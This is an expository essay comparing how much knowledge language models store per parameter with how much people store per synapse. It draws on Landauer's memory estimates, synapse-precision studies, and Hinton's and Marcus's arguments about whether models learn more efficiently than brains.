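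People also keep learning, whereas a model without search has no information about events after its training. Almost anyone who follows the news would outscore such a model on questions about last week's events.

Models also have knowledge that trivia quizzes don't measure. They can write in dozens of human languages and many programming languages, which takes a great deal of memory. Nobody has counted what models or people know outside quizzes, so the claim that models recall more facts than any person is well supported only for published facts. Whether a person holds more information in total is a separate question that depends on estimates of human memory in bits.

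## How many bits does a person hold per synapse?

*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) derives the best-known estimate of human memory, about a billion bits or 125 megabytes, from experiments on learning and forgetting. Spread over 100 trillion synapses, that is one bit for every 100,000 synapses. A language model can hold about two bits per parameter, which is about 200,000 times as much. This ratio is uncertain because a person may remember far more than Landauer could measure, and a synapse may not do the same job as a parameter.

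### How Landauer reached a billion bits

Older estimates of human memory were based on counts of neural impulses or synapses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) mentions John von Neumann's figure of 10²⁰ bits, which covers every impulse that a brain's neurons conduct in a lifetime. Other estimates assumed 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses with a few bits in each. We can learn little about memory from these figures because nobody knows how many of the impulses or synapses contribute to it. Landauer instead looked at what people could show they remembered.

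He analysed experiments, his own and other people's, in which participants read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Experimenters tested them minutes to days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which even a vague memory can help answer. Often a second group took the same test without having studied the material, to measure how much an intelligent person could guess. Only the difference between the two groups' scores counted as memory. The biography experiments rule out such guessing by making the facts random.

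Suppose people who have read a passage answer 90% of the true-or-false questions about it correctly, and people who haven't get half of them right. The formula that Collins and colleagues applied to their yes-or-no labels then gives about half a bit of memory per answer.

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes another way Landauer converted picture memory to bits. He supposed that the brain stores each picture as a random code, so a person would mistake a new picture for an old one whenever the two codes happened to match. With 14-bit codes, of which there are 16,384, someone who had studied 1,000 pictures would wrongly recognise about 6% of new ones. The fewer mistakes people make, the longer the codes must be. Landauer arrived at 10 to 14 bits per item, and much later a large experiment by Brady and colleagues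 gave 13.8.

Landauer then divided the bits by the time people had spent studying. According to Merkle, the rate was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, someone awake 16 hours a day gains 42 million bits a year and 2.9 billion in 70 years.

People also forget, and Landauer used measured rates of loss from very long-term memory as well as rates of input. As a made-up example, a person who lost 2% of their memories each year would have 1.6 billion bits left at age 70, and one who lost 10% would have 0.4 billion. Forgetting at these rates lowers the total by a factor of two to seven, but it stays near a billion.

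Landauer also worked backwards from the information people need to perform certain tasks. One such analysis used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and put each word at 30 to 50 bits. All the estimates came to around a billion bits. Merkle considers the result accurate to within a factor of ten, which was the accuracy Landauer wanted.

### What the tests could miss

The main objection to the estimate is that a memory test measures only what its questions cover. Fourteen bits are enough to tell an old picture from a new one, but someone who can also describe the scene has stored more. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. The experiments also used material that people had studied briefly, which leaves out what a child learns over years without study sessions, such as walking, seeing and recognising voices. These omissions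 make a billion bits too low as a total for everything the brain has learned. Another error makes the estimate too high, because laboratory participants are concentrating and few people concentrate for 16 hours a day.

*Cognitive Science*, the journal that published Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, later printed a critique, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), and Landauer wrote a reply. Mollica and Piantadosi refer readers to that exchange but still cite his figure as the estimate from human behaviour.

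A billion bits is far too high an estimate of the facts alone that a person remembers. At ten bits per fact, it would be 100 million facts, or about 3,900 new ones every day for 70 years. Most of the billion bits must therefore be memories of other things, such as sights, sounds and events. For the published facts that quizzes cover, the gap between people and models is probably wider than Landauer's figure implies.

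No experimenter could check the total by having someone report everything they remember. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, while the senses can take in roughly a billion. At 10 bits per second, reporting a billion bits nonstop would take three years, and reporting a trillion would take more than 3,000, so any estimate has to come from samples. Because people take in far more than they can express, their memory could be much larger than Landauer found, but the difference is not evidence that it is.

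### A separate estimate for language

Mollica and Piantadosi used a different method from Landauer's to estimate one part of human knowledge, the number of bits an English-speaking adult has learned about the language itself. They calculated this as the learner's uncertainty before learning minus the uncertainty afterwards.

| Knowledge of English | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
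| Meanings of words | 12 million | 0.55 to 40 million |
| Sounds that make up each word | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| Individual speech sounds | 750 | 375 to 1,500 |
| Grammar | 697 | 134 to 1,394 |
| Total | 12.5 million | 0.8 to 40.8 million |

Word meanings account for nearly all of the total and nearly all of the uncertainty. Mollica and Piantadosi assume that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms. They treat each meaning as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions, where each dimension is one way meanings can differ. They estimate from distances between nouns in WordNet, a database of related words, that learning a word gives about one bit per dimension, or 300 bits per word. Their lower bound assumes that children are born with all 40,000 meanings and only have to match them to the right words. There are 40,000 factorial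 possible matchings, and picking the right one takes 554,000 bits.

For word frequency, Mollica and Piantadosi asked 251 people which of two words was more common. They were right 76.6% of the time, which the researchers take to mean that people sort words into about four levels of frequency, or two bits per word. Their calculation counts every pair of words on the same level as an error, although a guess between two such words would be right half the time. Correcting for this gives about two levels, or one bit per word, which hardly changes the total.

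The number of bits needed to store a word's sounds depends heavily on how well a person can predict them. Someone who knew only how common each English sound is would need 43 bits to specify an average word, but someone who used the three preceding sounds to predict each one would need 16. Mollica and Piantadosi settle on 10 bits per word, well below Landauer's 30 to 50.

All of this knowledge comes to about 1% of Landauer's billion bits. At two bits per second, a person would gain about 115,000 bits a day, while learning English takes about 1,900 bits a day over 18 years. The two estimates are compatible, but this is a weak check, because the language figure would have contradicted Landauer's only if it had been near or above a billion bits. The language figure also doesn't measure how much people know about everything else.

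### The gap per connection

Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, divided by 100 trillion synapses, is 0.00001 bits per synapse. A model that holds two bits per parameter stores 200,000 times as much per parameter as a person does per synapse, or 300,000 times as much if the brain has 150 trillion synapses. At two bits each, a trillion parameters hold 2 trillion bits, and half a billion would be enough for everything in Landauer's estimate. The smallest landmark model in Li's quiz has about half a billion parameters.

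The gap shrinks quickly under other assumptions about the human side.

| Assumption about people | Bits per synapse | Gap to a parameter holding two bits |
|---|---|---|
| A billion bits in 100 trillion synapses | 0.00001 | 200,000 |
| Only 1% of synapses store such knowledge | 0.001 | 2,000 |
| Human memory is 1,000 times larger | 0.01 | 200 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |

Both adjustments are assumptions. A memory 1,000 times larger would hold a trillion bits, so a person would have to retain nearly 700 bits every waking second for 70 years. That is less than a millionth of what the senses can take in, but about 340 times the rate that Merkle reports from Landauer's experiments. The 1% is a placeholder for the possibility that most synapses serve other functions, such as vision and movement.

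The table also compares the most that models stored in the biography experiments, about two bits per parameter, with Landauer's estimate of what people retain. A fairer comparison would use the knowledge that a web-trained model actually holds. Extrapolating from the laboratory results gave 0.1 trillion to 4 trillion bits for Kimi K3, or about 0.03 to 1.5 bits for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters. At the low end, a parameter holds about 3,000 times as much as a synapse in the first row, down from 200,000 times, and in the last row a synapse holds about 30 times as much as a parameter.

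The same range affects whether a person or the model holds more information in total. Kimi K3 would hold 100 to 4,000 times as much as a person with a billion bits, but a person with a trillion bits could hold more than the model if the model is near the bottom of its range.

### How much a synapse could store

Comparing maximum capacities instead would require knowing how many bits a synapse can store. The most cited figure, 4.7 bits, comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015). They examined cases where an axon, the output fibre of one neuron, forms two synapses on the same dendrite, a branch on which another neuron receives signals. The two synapses have had the same history of signals on both sides. If learning sets the strength of a synapse precisely, they should be equally strong, and any difference between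 them shows how imprecise the process is.

Researchers used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. The block contained ten usable pairs of synapses connecting the same axon to the same dendrite, and tissue from two other rats supplied seven more. Larger synapses are stronger, so the team compared the volumes of the spine heads on which the synapses sit. Volumes within a pair typically varied by 8.3% of their average. Synapses from one axon on different dendrites, which had different histories, varied by 39%.

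The largest spine head in the tissue had 60 times the volume of the smallest. With 8.3% variation, two sizes must differ by about 17% to be told apart 69% of the time, a common standard in studies of perception. It takes about 26 successive increases of 17% to get from the smallest size to the largest, so a synapse has about 26 distinguishable sizes, or log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. A stricter standard of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

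According to the Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought*, scientists had assumed that a synapse stores one to two bits. The new estimate is between two and five times as many bits. The "10 times" in the title seems to refer to the number of synapse sizes.

Bartol and colleagues describe 4.7 bits as a lower bound, because more accurate measurements might reveal finer differences in size. But it is also the most that these 26 sizes can record. It measures how many settings a synapse can have, not how much of the animal's experience those settings reflect, so its counterpart in a model is the number of bits used to store a parameter rather than the two bits of knowledge that a parameter can hold. The average synapse probably carries less than 4.7 bits, since that figure requires all 26 sizes to be equally common and most synapses are small.

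At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses could store 470 trillion bits, or about 59 terabytes. This is 470,000 times Landauer's estimate of what people remember. The calculation assumes that human synapses resemble 17 pairs of rat synapses, although Bartol and colleagues cite a study of mouse cortex that found similarly matched pairs.

The match with the five bits per parameter that Collins and colleagues found is probably a coincidence. They measured how much information they could recover from trained networks, while the synapse figure comes from counting the sizes a synapse can have.

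### Is a synapse the counterpart of a parameter?

The number of parameters is the right quantity to use for a language model when comparing storage. It differs from the number of connections that signals pass through, because a model reuses the same parameters at every token. The amount of arithmetic affects a model's speed but not how much it can store. It is unclear whether one synapse in the brain should count as one parameter.

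Noise is a reason to count a synapse as holding less. A parameter has the same value every time the model uses it, but a synapse often fails to release any neurotransmitter when a signal arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many signals a synapse must average over to reduce this randomness to the 8.3% variation they had measured in synapse size. A synapse that releases neurotransmitter half the time needs 145 signals, which takes about two and a half minutes at one signal per second. One that releases it a tenth of the time needs about 1,300 signals, or 22 minutes. This averaging could explain how learning sets synapse sizes so precisely, since some of the chemical processes involved run for minutes or hours.

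Recall is much faster than that. A person can recognise a face in under a second, so the brain cannot be reading the exact strength of single synapses by averaging over time. It could instead add up the responses of many synapses that store the same value. By the same arithmetic, matching the measured precision from a single signal would take about 145 synapses, which would together store 4.7 bits, or 0.03 bits each. Recall may not need that much precision, so this figure illustrates how much noise could reduce storage per synapse and is not an estimate.

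The pairs of synapses in the rat tissue are a milder case of duplication. Two synapses with the same history and nearly the same size together store one value, so they act more like one parameter than two.

Some synapses may also never be trained. A language model's training algorithm works out how to adjust every parameter, but as far as anyone knows, a synapse has access only to nearby signals. This could make it much harder for the brain to use all its synapses, and many might keep roughly their initial strength. If so, the brain's effective number of parameters is well below 100 trillion.

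This argument is plausible but unproven. A model's parameters also start out random, so a random start doesn't put synapses at a particular disadvantage. The brain may train its synapses less thoroughly, but nobody has counted the synapses that experience leaves unchanged. The comparison was meant to help settle this question, so it would be circular to explain the gap by assuming that most synapses are untrained.

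A synapse could also count as more than one parameter, because its strength may take several numbers to describe, such as how quickly it recovers after use and how it responds to different messenger substances. In the rat tissue, the spines in each matched pair had similar neck diameters as well as similar head volumes, but across spines in general, a large head did not reliably go with a wide neck. Bartol and colleagues conclude from this that learning controls at least two features of a spine's shape. If the two vary independently, each synapse has two adjustable values.

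The wiring can store information too. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1965) roughly estimated how much for a neuron that connects to 100 of 10,000 possible neighbours. The choice of those 100 carries about 800 bits, or 8 bits per synapse, which is more than the 4.7 bits in a synapse's size. Nowinski's figure of 112 bits per synapse is much higher because his addresses cover the whole brain.

Wiring counts as memory only to the extent that experience shapes it, since a randomly wired brain would also take many bits to describe. Experience probably shapes some of it. The brain removes a large share of its synapses between early childhood and adulthood, so learning can work by influencing which ones survive. Adults also form some new synapses.

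Extra storage in each synapse would widen the gap with models. If a synapse is worth two parameters, the brain has the equivalent of 200 trillion parameters, and a billion remembered bits would fill an even smaller fraction of its capacity. The gap narrows only if fewer synapses are available for this kind of knowledge or if people remember much more than Landauer's tests could detect.

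## Does the gap show that the brain learns less efficiently?

By the simplest estimate, a language model stores 200,000 times as much knowledge per parameter as a person stores per synapse. Geoffrey Hinton argued in 2023 that a gap of this kind suggests that machines have a better learning procedure. But we would expect a similar gap if people encounter far less text than models do and have more synapses than they need. The gap alone is therefore weak evidence about whether brains or models learn better.

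### The argument of 2023

In October 2023, the CBS interviewer Scott Pelley asked Hinton whether AI systems learn better than the human mind. "I think they may be, yes," Hinton replied, according to the transcript in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023). The biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, he went on, and the brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot "knows far more than you do". To him this suggested that it had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". By connections he meant parameters in the one case and synapses in the other. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

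1. The largest chatbots have about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain.
2. Such a chatbot knows far more than any person.
3. Therefore a chatbot holds far more knowledge per connection than a person does.
4. The best explanation of this difference is that the two learn in different ways.
5. Therefore the chatbot probably has the better way of learning.

Hinton did not state step 4, but the conclusion depends on it.

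Hinton had made the same case five months earlier. Hamilton (2023) reports in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than humans* that Hinton put ChatGPT's underlying technology at 500 billion to a trillion connections and said that OpenAI's GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any single person. A few hundred times the knowledge in 100 to 200 times fewer connections than the brain is tens of thousands of times as much per connection. That is within roughly a factor of ten of the gap based on Landauer's estimate, although Hinton gave no source for "hundreds".

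Steps 1 to 3 hold up fairly well. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, but the largest open models have one to three trillion parameters. Quizzes support the claim about knowledge, at least for published facts. Hinton has since qualified that claim, saying in an October 2025 interview with Jon Stewart that a friend who knows a subject well is "probably a bit better" than the model on that subject (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). This doesn't affect the argument, which is about total knowledge. The size of the gap per connection is very uncertain, but models probably store more per connection than people do, unless people remember far more than Landauer's tests detected. Step 4 is much weaker, because models and people differ in more than how they learn.

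### What Hinton thought before and after

Hinton used to interpret the same numbers the opposite way. In a 2014 Reddit Q&A, he noted that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses but people live for only about a billion seconds, so they have many more parameters than data. He inferred that people must do much of their learning without anyone telling them the right answers, because only the senses could supply enough information, at about 100,000 constraints a second.

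Hinton repeated the point about data in a 2020 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*. He said neural networks were surprisingly good at learning from little data with a huge number of parameters, "but people are even better". He also called GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, a thousand times smaller than the brain (570 times is closer), and concluded that AI needed "a massive increase in scale". In 2020 he treated the models' small number of connections as a shortcoming to fix, but by 2023 he saw it as a sign of how well they learned.

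Hinton described his change of mind on a panel that CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT, recorded the day before the CBS broadcast. He said that for 50 years he had expected AI to work better the more it resembled the brain, but that he no longer really believed this. He dated the change to that spring, when he was thinking about how to make computers use less energy. It occurred to him that digital models might simply be better than brains. Engineers can make many copies of a model that behave identically, and the models "pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights". He suggested that such a system uses too much energy for evolution to have produced it.

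His more recent account is milder. In Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview after his 2024 Nobel Prize, he said that the biggest models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples, while people have plenty of connections but live for only about two billion seconds. Backpropagation, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters, is very good when experience is plentiful and connections are scarce. The brain has many connections and little experience, so "they are solving somewhat different problems".

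He said the same on the science show StarTalk in February 2026. He said that language models get "thousands of times more experience" than a person and that backpropagation is excellent at packing knowledge into few connections, but "that's not the problem we're solving." He said people need to extract as much as they can from each experience (The Singju Post, 2026).

Hinton did not retract his argument in either interview. He still holds that backpropagation packs knowledge more tightly than the brain does, but he no longer suggests that this makes it the better way to learn in general. His 2026 view is consistent with what he said in 2014, 2020 and 2023. He also concedes the main reply to the argument, that models know more because they have read more.

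### Bits kept per word

Another speaker on the CBMM panel, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. He said it was already there and held more information than any of the researchers could comprehend. He was explaining why language models had learned abstract concepts without a body or a simulated world to act in, but the same explanation applies to the facts they learned.

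Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the training text came to nearly 12 trillion words. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a person would need almost 150,000 years to hear them all without a break.

A person probably hears or reads about a billion words in a lifetime, to within a factor of three or four. This estimate assumes four and a half hours a day of listening or reading at speaking pace, which is about 40,000 words a day, for 70 years. Two hours a day would give under half a billion words, and 16 hours a day would give fewer than 4 billion. The 4.5 billion words of English Wikipedia would take several lifetimes to hear or read, and people can't remember articles they never came across.

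A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (about as much text as Kimi K2), can hold at most 16 billion bits at two bits per parameter. That is about 0.001 bits per training token. At four bits per parameter, about the highest rate measured for Transformers on random tokens, the limit is about 0.002 bits per token. A person who ends up with Landauer's estimate of a billion bits after a billion words has kept one bit per word, or several hundred times as much.

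That comparison overstates the human advantage, because Landauer's billion bits include memories of pictures, music and everything else that people take in while awake. His experiments also give an estimate for words alone. People gained about two bits per second whatever they were studying. At 2.5 words per second, that is 0.8 bits per word, which forgetting reduces by a factor of two to seven, to between 0.1 and 0.4 bits. The model keeps 0.0014 to 0.003 bits per word (a little more than per token, since words are longer). By this estimate, people still keep roughly 40 to 300 times as much per word. The estimate assumes that people listen to everything as attentively as Landauer's participants studied, so the true ratio is probably lower.

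### Two ratios that measure different things

So the model stores far more per connection, and the person keeps far more per word. Both statements can be true because knowledge has two ceilings. A learner cannot hold more than its connections have room for, and it cannot learn more than its experience contains. In symbols,

*K* ≤ min(*c* × *P*, *i* × *N*)

where *K* is the knowledge held in bits, *P* is the number of connections, *c* is the number of bits each can store, *N* is the number of words met, and *i* is the number of bits worth learning in an average word.

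The small model's knowledge is limited by its capacity. Its 16 billion bits are full once each word of its training text has contributed 0.0014 bits, and web text surely contains more than that. More training text would only lower the number of bits kept per word, without adding to the total. A person's knowledge is limited by experience, since a billion words would have to contain 100,000 bits each to put one bit into every synapse. More synapses would not add to what the person knows, and would only lower the number of bits per synapse.

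| | Model with 8 billion parameters | Kimi K2 | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Words met | 11 trillion | 12 trillion | 1 billion |
| Bits held | 16 billion at most | 2 trillion at most | 1 billion |
| Bits per connection | 2 at most | 2 at most | 0.00001 |
| Bits per word | 0.0014 at most | 0.17 at most | 1 |

The table includes Kimi K2 because it was trained on about as many words as the small model, also by backpropagation. It could still store about 120 times as much per word, entirely because it is larger. In a model this large, capacity may not be what limits storage, because many facts appear too rarely in web text for the model to store them. The two-trillion figure for Kimi K2 is therefore more likely to be too high than the 16 billion for the small model.

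Bits per connection can change just as much while the learning algorithm stays the same. In the biography experiments, a model of 258 million parameters was about the right size to learn the biographies of ten million people, which contain 516 million bits. The biographies of only 100,000 people would contain 5.8 million bits. If the same model learned those perfectly, it would hold 0.02 bits per parameter, about 90 times less than a full model, because it had less to learn.

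A person who never forgot anything would also store little per synapse. If everything they read or heard were as dense with facts as the invented biographies, at about one bit per word, they would hold a billion bits after a billion words. That is 0.00001 bits per synapse, the same figure that Landauer's estimate gives for real people. If the text were ten times as dense, a parameter holding two bits would still store 20,000 times as much as a synapse. Most of the gap per connection would remain even if the brain learned from language flawlessly, so the gap can't measure how badly the brain learns.

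### Is a person really short of experience?

The reply depends on counting experience in words or, as Hinton does, in seconds. Counted in raw sensory input, a person receives far more data than a language model and keeps almost none of it. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ bits over 70 years of waking life. That is about 6,000 times the 2.4 × 10¹⁴ bits in a model's 15 trillion training tokens, at 16 bits each. Even Hinton's cautious figure of 100,000 constraints a second gives 100 trillion constraints over his billion seconds, one for each synapse.

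Much of that input is repetitive, since what the eyes see in one second is nearly the same as what they saw the second before, and hardly any of it helps with the facts in a quiz. Looking at trees and faces, for example, doesn't teach anyone who composed the *Enigma Variations*. The evidence for Hinton's premise that a chatbot knows more than a person comes from published facts, which people learn mostly through language. Words are therefore the right thing to count for those facts, but not for a claim about everything the brain learns, and it is unclear what the right measure would be for that.

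### What would a fair test look like?

To find out which of two learning algorithms is better, one would train both on the same data with the same number of connections and see which learns more. Allen-Zhu and Li did this for different network designs. Nobody can do it for people and models, because nobody can fill a brain to its limit and measure what it holds. We therefore know that backpropagation stores knowledge densely, but we don't know whether the brain could do the same if it had to.

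Learning from few examples is easier to study, and people seem to have a clear advantage there. They remember some of a passage after studying it briefly. The biography models stored only half as much after 100 exposures to each fact as they did after 1,000, and they stored nothing usable from facts that appeared about once.

On the CBMM panel, Hinton objected that researchers had been comparing what an MIT undergraduate can learn from a little data with what an untrained neural network can learn from it, even though the undergraduate starts with a great deal of prior knowledge. He said a large trained model learns a new task from a few examples nearly as well as the undergraduate does. Hamilton reports a similar comparison, in which a trained physicist absorbs a new experimental result much faster than a high school student.

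The comparison with a blank network is unfair, because Landauer's participants were adults who already knew the language and much else. But the panel heard no measurements, and when a model learns from a few examples, they are usually in its prompt and its parameters don't change as they would in training. The model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, while the undergraduate may remember it for years. Hinton's evidence is about how well a trained model uses new information, not how efficiently it stores information in its connections.

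Training a model from scratch on only a billion words would match a person's reading more closely, though the model would still lack everything the person had seen and done. The biography results suggest that it would remember few facts that appeared only once or twice. That would be evidence that backpropagation learns poorly from small amounts of data, but it would leave open whether backpropagation learns better than the brain from large amounts.

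### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, annotated the CBS transcript in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* He rejects the comparison of connections outright. He points out that the brain has more than a thousand types of neuron and that it matters which types a synapse joins, while chatbots have nothing like this.

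He is right that synapses and parameters differ, but it's less clear whether this favors the brain or the model. If the type of neuron makes each synapse equivalent to more than one parameter, the gap widens. The objection favors the brain only if the differences mean most synapses do jobs other than storing facts.

Marcus also denies that a chatbot's contents amount to knowledge in the human sense. He writes that chatbots contain some information, but that it is "often both patchy and problematic". Chatbots have falsely said that Elon Musk died in a car crash and that Marcus owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. They can also learn that Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Pfeiffer and still fail to infer that Mary Pfeiffer is his mother.

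These examples date from 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. The weaknesses have not gone away entirely, since AI agents still buzzed in with wrong answers in Gor and colleagues' tournaments. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that the Tom Cruise failure, at least in newer models, comes more from trouble recalling knowledge than from not having stored it. The best models also still score well ahead of most people on quizzes that give no credit for wrong answers. Marcus's point makes the second step of Hinton's argument less impressive but does not overturn it.

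Elsewhere in the same piece, Marcus comes close to the reply about reading. Hinton had said that predicting the next word really accurately takes intelligence. Marcus answers that anyone with a large enough database of sentences could do a half-decent job by finding the most similar one, and that models train on "pretty much the entire internet". He adds that he could do it himself in Ancient Greek, without understanding the language, if he had a big enough database. He allows that language models do more than look things up. Marcus uses this argument only against Hinton's claim about understanding. It works better against the claim about learning, because models have certainly been trained on more text than anyone alive has read, while it is hard to settle whether they understand it.

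### Could the brain use anything like backpropagation?

If the brain had no good way of working out which synapses to change, that would be a reason to think it learns less efficiently, regardless of the storage figures. The Indian Panorama's *AI scientists are producing new theories of how the brain learns* reports that a single task may involve millions of neurons, and that scientists have struggled to explain how the brain determines which synapses to strengthen or weaken, and by how much.

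Hinton explains the problem to Mounk using a network that has to recognise birds. A crude way to train it would be to make one connection slightly stronger, run a few hundred pictures through the network, and keep the change if the answers improve. Testing each of a billion connections once would take a billion separate trials. Backpropagation instead sends the network's error backwards through the same connections and works out the changes to all of them at once. Hinton estimates that this reduces the work by a factor of a billion.

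The brain can't learn by testing one synapse at a time. At one trial a second, a lifetime of two billion seconds would be enough to test only one in every 50,000 synapses, once. The brain must adjust many synapses together, and neuroscientists don't know how. Backpropagation as computers run it needs the error to travel back along the connections that carried the signal forward, but a chemical synapse passes signals in only one direction. A rule that uses only local signals would avoid this problem. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed one in 1949, under which a connection grows stronger whenever one neuron fires shortly before the other. Hinton told Jon Stewart, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that computer simulations showed the rule fails on its own because every connection becomes strong and all the neurons fire together, causing a seizure.

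Hinton spent much of his career looking for a better answer. In 2014 he saw "a small chance" that the cortex does backpropagation through several layers, according to KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA*. About a decade later, he told Mounk that many theories now try to explain how the cortex could get the information that backpropagation provides, and that some are moderately plausible but none works really well. By 2026 he saw the brain's surplus of connections as a reason to think it might use something other than backpropagation.

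He told Mounk that the brain might have some other way of finding out which connections to change, one that "might let you learn faster", so he does not claim that the alternative must be worse. Such a method could be poor at storing knowledge in every connection and still be better than backpropagation at learning from a single example. A brain with 100 trillion synapses and a billion words to learn from would lose very little by using it.

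## Why might a brain need far more synapses than it has facts to store?

The billion bits in Landauer's estimate would fit into 500 million synapses at two bits each. About 70,000 of the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons have that many synapses. The brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, much of it to pass signals between neurons. If the brain only had to remember what Landauer tested, evolution would probably have favored a far smaller one. The surplus has several plausible explanations, and more than one may be right.

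### Synapses that do other work

Most synapses may serve sight, movement and other skills, which Landauer's experiments barely tested. If so, facts are only a small part of what a brain learns.

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps to control movement, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons but few of its synapses. Most of its neurons are granule cells, which receive only four or five inputs each, or about 0.3 trillion synapses in all. Its large Purkinje cells receive 100,000 to 200,000 each, but there are only about 15 million of them, so they add just 1.5 to 3 trillion. The neocortex has 150 trillion synapses, so the cerebellum's share is about 2%, too small to account for much of the brain's total.

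By common estimates, vision takes up about a quarter of the cortex's surface, and vision, hearing, touch and movement together take up about half. Leaving those areas out would cut the gap between knowledge stored per parameter and per synapse from 200,000 times to 100,000 times. Closing the gap this way would require at most one synapse in 200,000 to be available for the memories Landauer measured.

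Maps of the cortex can't rule out that facts use only a small share of its synapses, because no region is reserved for one job. Areas that process sight also store what particular objects look like, and other areas handle planning, speech and judgements about people as well as facts. The effects of injury are evidence against a very small store in one place. Even a small stroke kills millions of neurons, so if 70,000 neighbouring neurons held everything a person knew, an unlucky stroke could erase it all and leave the rest of the mind intact, but doctors don't see such patients. Facts could instead be scattered thinly among synapses that do other work, in which case anatomy can't show what share of synapses they use.

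This account also does not explain why the other skills need so many synapses. Programs that recognise objects in photographs work with billions of parameters or fewer, whereas a quarter of the neocortex has nearly 40 trillion synapses. The brain may need more because people do far more with their eyes than label pictures, and because the eyes supply much more data than words do. The explanation would fail if the visual cortex turned out to hold as little learned information per synapse as Landauer's figure implies for memory.

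### Learning from few examples

Spare synapses may let a brain learn quickly. A perceptron with 100 weights can learn at most about 200 random yes-or-no labels. If it has only ten to learn, about one in 1,000 of its possible weight settings gets every label right, because each label on average rules out half of the remaining settings. Near the limit, hardly any setting works, and each correction is likely to spoil labels the perceptron has already learned. A nearly empty network can therefore learn a new item with a small change, while a nearly full one needs many repetitions.

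Statisticians traditionally warned against models with more parameters than data, because such models can fit the accidents of their examples and then fail on new ones. In an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), Hinton described testing this worry with a network that had about as many parameters per training example as the brain has synapses. He counted each fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one spot, as one example. A person makes five to ten billion fixations in a lifetime and has 100 trillion synapses, which is at least 10,000 synapses per example. At that ratio, a network trained on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, would have about 600 million parameters. Hinton said that he had trained one with something like half a billion parameters and "a few tricks", and that it worked. He explained that so large a network soon makes no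 errors on its training images and then stops learning.

Such a network looks extremely wasteful by the measure applied to brains. Each image has one of ten labels, which is 3.3 bits, so all 60,000 labels carry about 200,000 bits. Spread across half a billion parameters, that is at most 0.0004 bits each, or a five-thousandth of what a model filled to capacity holds per parameter. Hinton trained the network by backpropagation, so a poor learning algorithm can't explain the low figure.

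The example shows that a huge surplus of parameters can be harmless, but not that it helps, since much smaller networks also read these digits well. Training programs also normally show a network each image many times, whereas a person makes each fixation only once.

There is better evidence that spare capacity speeds up learning. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala et al., 2022) found that larger language models memorized their training text faster than smaller ones and forgot less of it during training. In Song and Ye's timing runs, small models needed about 80 times as many passes to memorize data that filled half their capacity as data that filled a tenth of it.

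The biography experiments support the same conclusion. Models stored about half as much per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact as after 1,000, so a model roughly twice as large could store the same facts with a tenth as many exposures.

If larger networks kept needing fewer exposures, down to a single one, a very large surplus of synapses would make sense as a way to learn something the first time. None of these experiments shows that the pattern continues that far. Song and Ye's models were tiny, and the biography models stored nothing usable from facts that appeared about once. The explanation would fail if even the largest networks still needed, say, ten exposures. The largest language models still often miss facts that appear only a few times in web text, which may count against the explanation, but those models also have trillions of other words to learn from and are much fuller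 than a brain appears to be.

### Learning in sequence

A brain might need extra synapses to protect old memories, because each new memory may overwrite part of an old one. People experience events in the order they happen, usually once, whereas developers can shuffle a language model's training text and repeat any part of it as often as they like.

*Online Memorization of Random Firing Sequences by a Recurrent Neural Network* (Murer and Loeliger, 2020) analyses what a simple network can memorize with and without repetition. The network has *L* neurons, each with a connection from every neuron, and must learn a random sequence of firing patterns so that each pattern triggers the next. In both cases, the learning rule adjusts each connection using only information available at the neurons it joins.

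With many passes through the sequence, the network can learn *L* patterns. Each neuron then has *L* weights with which to get *L* answers right. If neurons fire half the time, each answer carries one bit, so the network stores at least one bit per connection whatever its size. With a single pass, the proof guarantees only a small constant multiplied by *L*/ln *L* patterns, where ln is the natural logarithm. The guaranteed storage per connection is then

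*C* / ln *L*

bits, which shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

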